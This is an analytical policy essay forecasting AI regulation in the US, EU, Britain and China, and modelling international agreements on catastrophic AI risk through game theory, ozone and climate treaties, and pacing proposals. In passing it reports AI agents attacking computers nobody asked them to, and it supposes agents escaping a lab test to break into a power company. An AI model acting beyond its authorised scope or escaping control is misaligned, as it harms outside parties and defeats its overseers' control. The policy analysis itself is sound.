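| By 31 January 2027, the White House or the companies confirm that all six companies in its AI accord have hired outside auditors | 60% | A company refuses and the government does nothing |
| By 31 December 2027, the US government orders a developer to withdraw or restrict a released model | 30% | A serious accident leads to no order, or an order follows a technical report alone |
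| By 31 December 2027, a federal law lets the government block the release of a frontier model | 20% | Congress passes one without a new accident or a concession to industry |
| By 31 December 2027, a federal law overrides the main duties in California's, New York's or Illinois's frontier law | 10% | An override passes with no federal duties in return |
| By 31 December 2027, a fourth state enacts a frontier AI law | 75% | No state does, or the next one leans Republican |
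| The EU's duties for hiring software begin to apply on 2 December 2027 | 75% | The EU postpones them again although the standards are ready |
| By 31 December 2027, the British government introduces a bill with binding duties for frontier developers | 20% | A bill appears without an accident or a change in other countries' rules |
| By 31 December 2027, China has a binding rule in force that specifically addresses catastrophic risks from the most capable models | 15% | China adopts one while its companies are still behind American ones |

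The first prediction, which can be checked within weeks, is that six companies will keep their pledge to hire outside auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, but hiring an auditor is cheap, particularly with no stated deadline for finishing the audit. The companies also know from the June order to Anthropic what the government can do to them. The main doubt is whether all six will publicly confirm that they have hired an auditor.

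The explanations predict different triggers for orders against particular models. If officials respond to assessed risk, the British test results for GPT-6.2 Astra alone should lead them to restrict it in some way. The model should stay on sale until something goes wrong if they respond to public fear instead. The second seems more likely, because the model went on sale despite its "Critical" cyber rating.

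A federal law that lets the government block a model has to pass two tests. There is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that both houses pass one by the end of 2027, since most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and Democrats would need Republican help. If they do, there is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the president signs it or that Congress overrides a veto. Together these give

$$0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$$

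or 20 per cent. A serious accident would raise both figures. An override of state laws is less likely, because Democrats have little reason to accept one without strong federal duties in return.

The states have no such obstacle. Maryland, New Jersey and Washington are politically and economically similar to the three states with frontier laws, and they could copy the same template. A frontier law in Utah would be more informative. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of SAFE AI, represents Utah and wants to leave it room to set its own safeguards. If Utah passed a frontier law before any of those three, it would show that party matters less than it has seemed to.

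The industry-interests explanation predicts that the EU will delay the duties again, while the legal-institutions explanation predicts that they will start on time, because the dates are now fixed in law and only a new law can change them. The last delay took about eight months from proposal to law. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose another by about the end of March 2027. If it has not done so by then, the probability that the duties start on time should rise to about 90 per cent.

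The explanations' predictions differ most for Britain. Official assessments, public opinion and the parliamentary system all make a law more likely, while the risk of losing investment and the rules that already bind developers elsewhere make one less likely. The probability of a law is low because eight months of warnings in 2026 did not lead to one.

In China, assessed risk and industry interests favor opposite policies. The government could quickly turn its official warnings about loss of control into a binding rule, but that could slow Chinese companies, which are still trying to catch up with American ones. The next binding rules are therefore more likely to cover what AI may say, or how children use it, than catastrophic risk. An accident inside China could change this within months.

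An event given a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five, so one wrong forecast would not refute an explanation. A fairer check is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a prediction of 20 per cent scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25. If the eight probabilities are well judged, their score should average about 0.17. But several of them depend on the same American politics, so one large accident or one deal in Congress could make the whole set look much better or worse than it is.

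## What this means for international agreements on catastrophic AI risk

An AI catastrophe that starts in one country could kill people in others, so no government can fully protect its citizens with national rules alone. The terms an international agreement needs depend on why national rules differ. Governments that disagree about the danger need evidence that they all trust. If they agree about the danger but restraint would cost some of them more, payments or penalties can give those governments a reason to comply. If companies have talked a government out of a rule that would benefit the country, that government needs commitments that later lobbying cannot easily undo. If rules differ because governments have different courts and legislatures, they can agree on a common outcome and let each country reach it through its own laws.

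### A race between two states

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each choose between racing to build the most capable AI and restraining their developers. A state that races against a restrained rival gains $10 billion in commercial and military advantages, and the rival loses $10 billion. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Each state that races also adds a probability *q* of a catastrophe that would cost each state $500 billion. The table shows the expected results in billions of dollars.

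| | *q* = 3 per cent | *q* = 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Only A races | A −5, B −25 | A +5, B −15 |
| Both race | A −30, B −30 | A −10, B −10 |

At 3 per cent, each state does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so they don't need a treaty. At 1 per cent, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and lose $10 billion each, although they would have lost nothing if both had held back.

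Racing changes a state's own result by 10 − 500*q* billion dollars, so a state breaks even when the probability *q* is 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, each state gains $5 billion by racing, and any certain penalty above $5 billion would make both hold back. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty must be above $20 billion.

Suppose A puts *q* at 3 per cent and B puts it at 1 per cent, so A holds back and B races. Better evidence would solve the problem if it led B to adopt A's estimate. But if A adopted B's estimate instead, both would race, and the chance of a catastrophe would double. Shared evidence is therefore enough by itself only if it shows that the danger is above the break-even point.

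Payments can help when states agree about the danger but face different costs. Suppose both put *q* at 3 per cent, but B has a larger AI industry and would gain $16 billion from a lead. Racing would then be worth a net $1 billion to B and cost A $25 billion. If A paid B $5 billion to hold back, both would be better off. But other states might then threaten to race to get paid.

The example is heavily simplified. The states decide only once, whereas real governments can retaliate next year against a rival that races this year, which makes cooperation easier. There are only two states, and their companies have no say. Restraint also costs nothing if both states choose it. If it delayed medicines and economic growth worth $12 billion to each state, then at 1 per cent both would prefer the race, in which they lose only $10 billion. Finally, every state that races is equally careless in the example,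 although a real state might race and still spend heavily on safety.

### Why Montreal worked better than Kyoto

For the United States, protecting the ozone layer was like the 3 per cent case. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares the 1987 Montreal Protocol with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and argues that American decisions largely determined how both turned out.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
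|---|---|---|
| Prominent estimates for the United States | Benefits far above costs | Costs far above benefits |
| US Senate | Ratified it unanimously | Voted 95 to 0 against such a treaty |
| Large American companies | Supported international controls from 1986 | Opposed it |
| Results by 2007 | Emissions of the chemicals down by over 95 per cent | Many countries missing their targets, and none for China |

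American officials estimated that damage to the ozone layer would cause more than five million extra deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The president's economic advisers found that preventing these deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. In Sunstein's view, the United States would have gained from making the cuts even if no other country had joined. Some of the most influential studies of the Kyoto Protocol suggested that the United States would lose from it even if every country complied. Sunstein does not endorse these figures, and other economists thought they understated the harm from climate change. But the figures help explain what the government did, because officials believed them.

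Industry interests could also explain the same history. In the 1970s DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, dismissed the danger to the ozone layer as speculation. In 1978 the United States banned most CFCs in spray cans, which left American producers with less to lose from a treaty and more reason to look for substitutes. DuPont supported an international freeze in 1986, after making progress on substitutes. It also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production would not move to countries outside the treaty. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

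Shared evidence did not quickly persuade European governments to limit CFCs. In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. When negotiations became serious at the end of 1986, France, Italy and Britain still wanted to wait and learn more. Britain exported CFCs, and one of the world's largest producers had a strong influence on its government. But neither Britain nor the United States was simply the more cautious country, because their roles were reversed on climate change. Britain supported limits and the United States opposed them, as Orszag and Dinan (2008) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*.

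The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that didn't join. Its members restricted trade with them, which made it expensive to rely on other countries' efforts without contributing.

Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein pays too little attention to how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. CFCs had a limited number of uses, while almost everything people do releases greenhouse gases. With only two treaties to compare, we cannot tell how much this difference mattered relative to costs and benefits. AI is closer to the climate case because people use it for almost everything and a more capable model has no harmless substitute. But only a few companies build frontier models, much as a few companies made most CFCs, so there are far fewer businesses to regulate than for greenhouse gases.

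DuPont's change of mind suggests that national rules can help bring about a treaty. Developers that already have to follow EU or California rules have a reason to want their foreign competitors to have the same duties.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Governments may agree that a sufficiently capable AI model would be catastrophic but not know how capable it would have to be. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation among 400 students at a German university, who played in groups of ten.

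Each player had €11 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. Others were given only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both. A spinning wheel determined the unknown numbers after everyone had bought their chips.

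| What the players did not know | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. When the threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each. If I buy 15 too, I pay €6, get €0.75 back and avoid losing €15. If I buy none, we all lose €15.

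If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone wants somebody else to buy it.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg examined how much uncertainty it takes to cause this collapse. Buying enough chips to be safe makes sense for each player only if

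$$\text{range of possible thresholds} \leq \frac{15}{1 - 0.05} \approx 15.8 \text{ chips}$$

The results, from 500 players, fit the prediction well.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

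The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the two studies probably share those games.

If governments behave like these students, modest improvements in AI testing will not produce a treaty. Even when the range of uncertainty narrowed from 100 chips to 30, no group avoided the loss. The fact that only two countries lead in AI would not help, because the dividing line in the formula does not depend on the number of players.

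But unlike students with a few euros at stake, governments negotiate for years, watch one another and can punish a country that breaks its word. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend using such punishments, for example trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's. Another option is a technical standard that becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it, as happened with rules to stop oil tankers from polluting the sea. Safety tests for AI models might work the same way. If enough large markets accepted the same test, a developer would have to pass it to sell almost anywhere.

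### How lobbying affects treaties

Most economic models of treaties treat each country as a single decision-maker. Dietz, Marchiori and Tavoni (2012), in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*, add lobbying. In their model, governments first decide whether to sign an agreement. Lobby groups then offer campaign money that depends on how strict the policy is, and each government chooses a policy to maximise

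$$G = \gamma W + (1 - \gamma) C$$

where *W* is the nation's welfare, *C* is the money from all lobby groups and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on welfare. If only industry lobbies, the effect is that the government counts industry's gains in full and multiplies everyone else's gains and losses by *γ*.

We can apply this to the race between two states. Suppose *q* is 3 per cent, AI companies get the whole $10 billion from a lead, other people bear the whole cost of a catastrophe and *γ* is 0.5. The government then values racing at

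$$10 - 0.5 \times 0.03 \times 500 = 2.5$$

billion dollars, so it races, although the country as a whole loses $5 billion. Evidence could still change its mind, but only by raising *q* above 4 per cent instead of 2.

The model also gives a reason to place penalties on AI companies rather than the general public. A $3 billion penalty would be enough if it fell on the companies, for example by closing foreign markets to them. If it fell on the public, it would have to be above $5 billion, because the government counts only half of it.

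A government that can resist pressure from AI companies today may fear that its successor won't. It could sign a treaty with penalties for leaving, so that companies would lose money if a later government withdrew. The penalties would also make a bad rule harder to abandon. Regular reviews, in which members can loosen the limits if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected, would reduce that risk.

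Environmental groups lobby too, and Dietz and colleagues find that lobbying can make countries more willing to cut pollution without an agreement. However, all countries in their model are identical, so it cannot show which real governments would do this.

### Shared evidence on AI

The *International AI Safety Report* and joint testing by national institutes address the possibility that governments disagree about the danger. They make it harder for a government to claim that nobody has shown what the models can do. They do not establish whether the chance of a catastrophe is closer to 1 per cent or 3 per cent, which determines whether a government races in the two-state example. Experts could publish a range of probabilities for each hazard, together with the test results that would change it. Governments might still disagree, but they could identify which estimates or evidence they disputed.

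According to the University of Turku's comparison, the United States and the EU often work together through the G7, the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes, while China prefers the United Nations. A finding from one of these groups may therefore carry little weight with governments outside it. Some governments also see new models long before others do.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, and Britain will hold its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced that Andy Burnham would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

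- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

These are outcomes, so each country could pursue them through its own laws, which would suit governments with very different institutions. But nobody knows how to achieve the one about control. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that no known method can make a model reliably do what its developers want. A strict reading of the guardrail would therefore rule out today's best models, while a loose one would let a government sign it and go on racing. The institute plans to publish proposed standards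 before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these will be much more useful if they include a test that a model can fail.

The announcement mentions no payments or penalties, so the Compact gives little incentive to join to a government that accepts the danger but fears losing its lead. The governments with the largest leads are also the ones whose participation matters most. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain must get the United States and China on board.

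Britain's position matches what the classification of pushers and draggers predicts for a vulnerable country with a small AI industry. It is asking for strict international rules and, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), putting them ahead of a domestic law. Fear may also have played a part. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham spoke of evidence that AI had assisted an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before.

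### Slowing down together

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. Under the plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

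The evaluators are the most practical part. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could check whether a company was keeping its promises, which would make a penalty more credible. This is much harder between rival states. A Chinese evaluator at Anthropic, or an American one at a Chinese company, might learn enough to help a competitor at home. Evaluators also cannot inspect a project they don't know exists.

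In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade, but a country could escape those restrictions by joining. If the United States keeps its chip controls whatever China does, they may slow China's AI development but give China no reason to limit it voluntarily. Offering to relax some of the controls in return for limits that inspectors could verify would give China a reason, but it would also reduce the American lead.

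According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI instead proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

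An agreed limit would at least give everyone the same number to aim for, which the students with an uncertain threshold lacked. But students cooperated around a known threshold because missing it cost them money. The real danger from AI might begin well above an agreed limit, or below it, so a lab that exceeded the limit would suffer no automatic loss, and governments would have to impose a penalty.

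The two proposals would also affect competition differently. A fixed limit on capability would let others catch up once the leader reached it, whereas slowing everyone down at the same rate would keep the leader ahead. Amodei writes that pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead in AI, but that argument is unlikely to persuade Beijing as well as Washington. Chinese companies are a few months behind, so their government should find a fixed limit much more attractive.

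In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a similar objection about companies and argues that the industry should not police itself. Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing it down. His worry may be sincere, but a slowdown would still benefit the leading company. Governments could reduce this problem by setting the limits themselves and exempting developers well below the frontier.

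Antitrust law is another reason for governments to set the limits. Competitors who agree to release better products more slowly can look like a cartel, and their customers may pay more for older models. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. A limit set by law would avoid most of this difficulty, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

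The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Its September accord with six AI companies covers internal controls, board oversight and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Because the accord is voluntary, it offers little protection against later lobbying or a change of mind.

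### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. The previous official talks had taken place two years earlier (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments formally established the dialogue, planned another exchange for November and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments.

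The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government. A quick call could help persuade them otherwise. The channel costs almost nothing and requires no inspections, but it does not change what either state would gain by racing.

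The dialogue might eventually bring the two governments' assessments closer together, but they still differ. At the September summit, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments also have little trust to build on. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining an advantage.

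### One hazard at a time

An agreement on a single hazard may be easier to reach than one on AI in general, because it can cost much less. Suppose the two states agree only to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons. Few paying customers want such help, so a state that broke the agreement might gain only $1 billion. If a catastrophe would still cost each state $500 billion, each should restrain its developers without any penalty as long as doing so lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than

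$$\frac{1}{500} = 0.2 \text{ per cent}$$

which is a tenth of the break-even point for the whole race. British and Chinese official bodies have both warned about this danger, so a disagreement over the evidence should be a smaller obstacle too.

Agreements that are easy for governments to accept may also achieve little. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government seemed eager to hand these decisions to AI, so the agreement may have changed nothing. Even the Montreal Protocol partly confirmed what governments already wanted, since many countries cut their CFC emissions before it took effect and by more than it required. But it also drew in countries that had resisted controls.

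Some hazards are also hard to separate from useful AI capabilities. A model that is good at writing software will usually be good at finding flaws in it, and companies will not give up coding ability to prevent that. An agreement on cyberattacks would therefore have to cover how companies test, guard and release models rather than what the models can do. Loss of control is even harder to separate, because any sufficiently capable system could cause it.

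General principles can be a first step towards a more specific agreement. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol. But they also signed one on climate change in 1992, five years before the Kyoto Protocol, so starting with general principles doesn't guarantee that a later agreement will be effective.

Quick incident reporting would be the easiest of Burnham's guardrails to turn into a specific duty. Governments could promise to tell one another within 72 hours of learning that an AI agent had attacked outsiders. New York and Illinois chose the same deadline for their frontier AI laws. California would have to shorten its deadline, and the EU would have to set an exact one. The United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel that could carry these reports.
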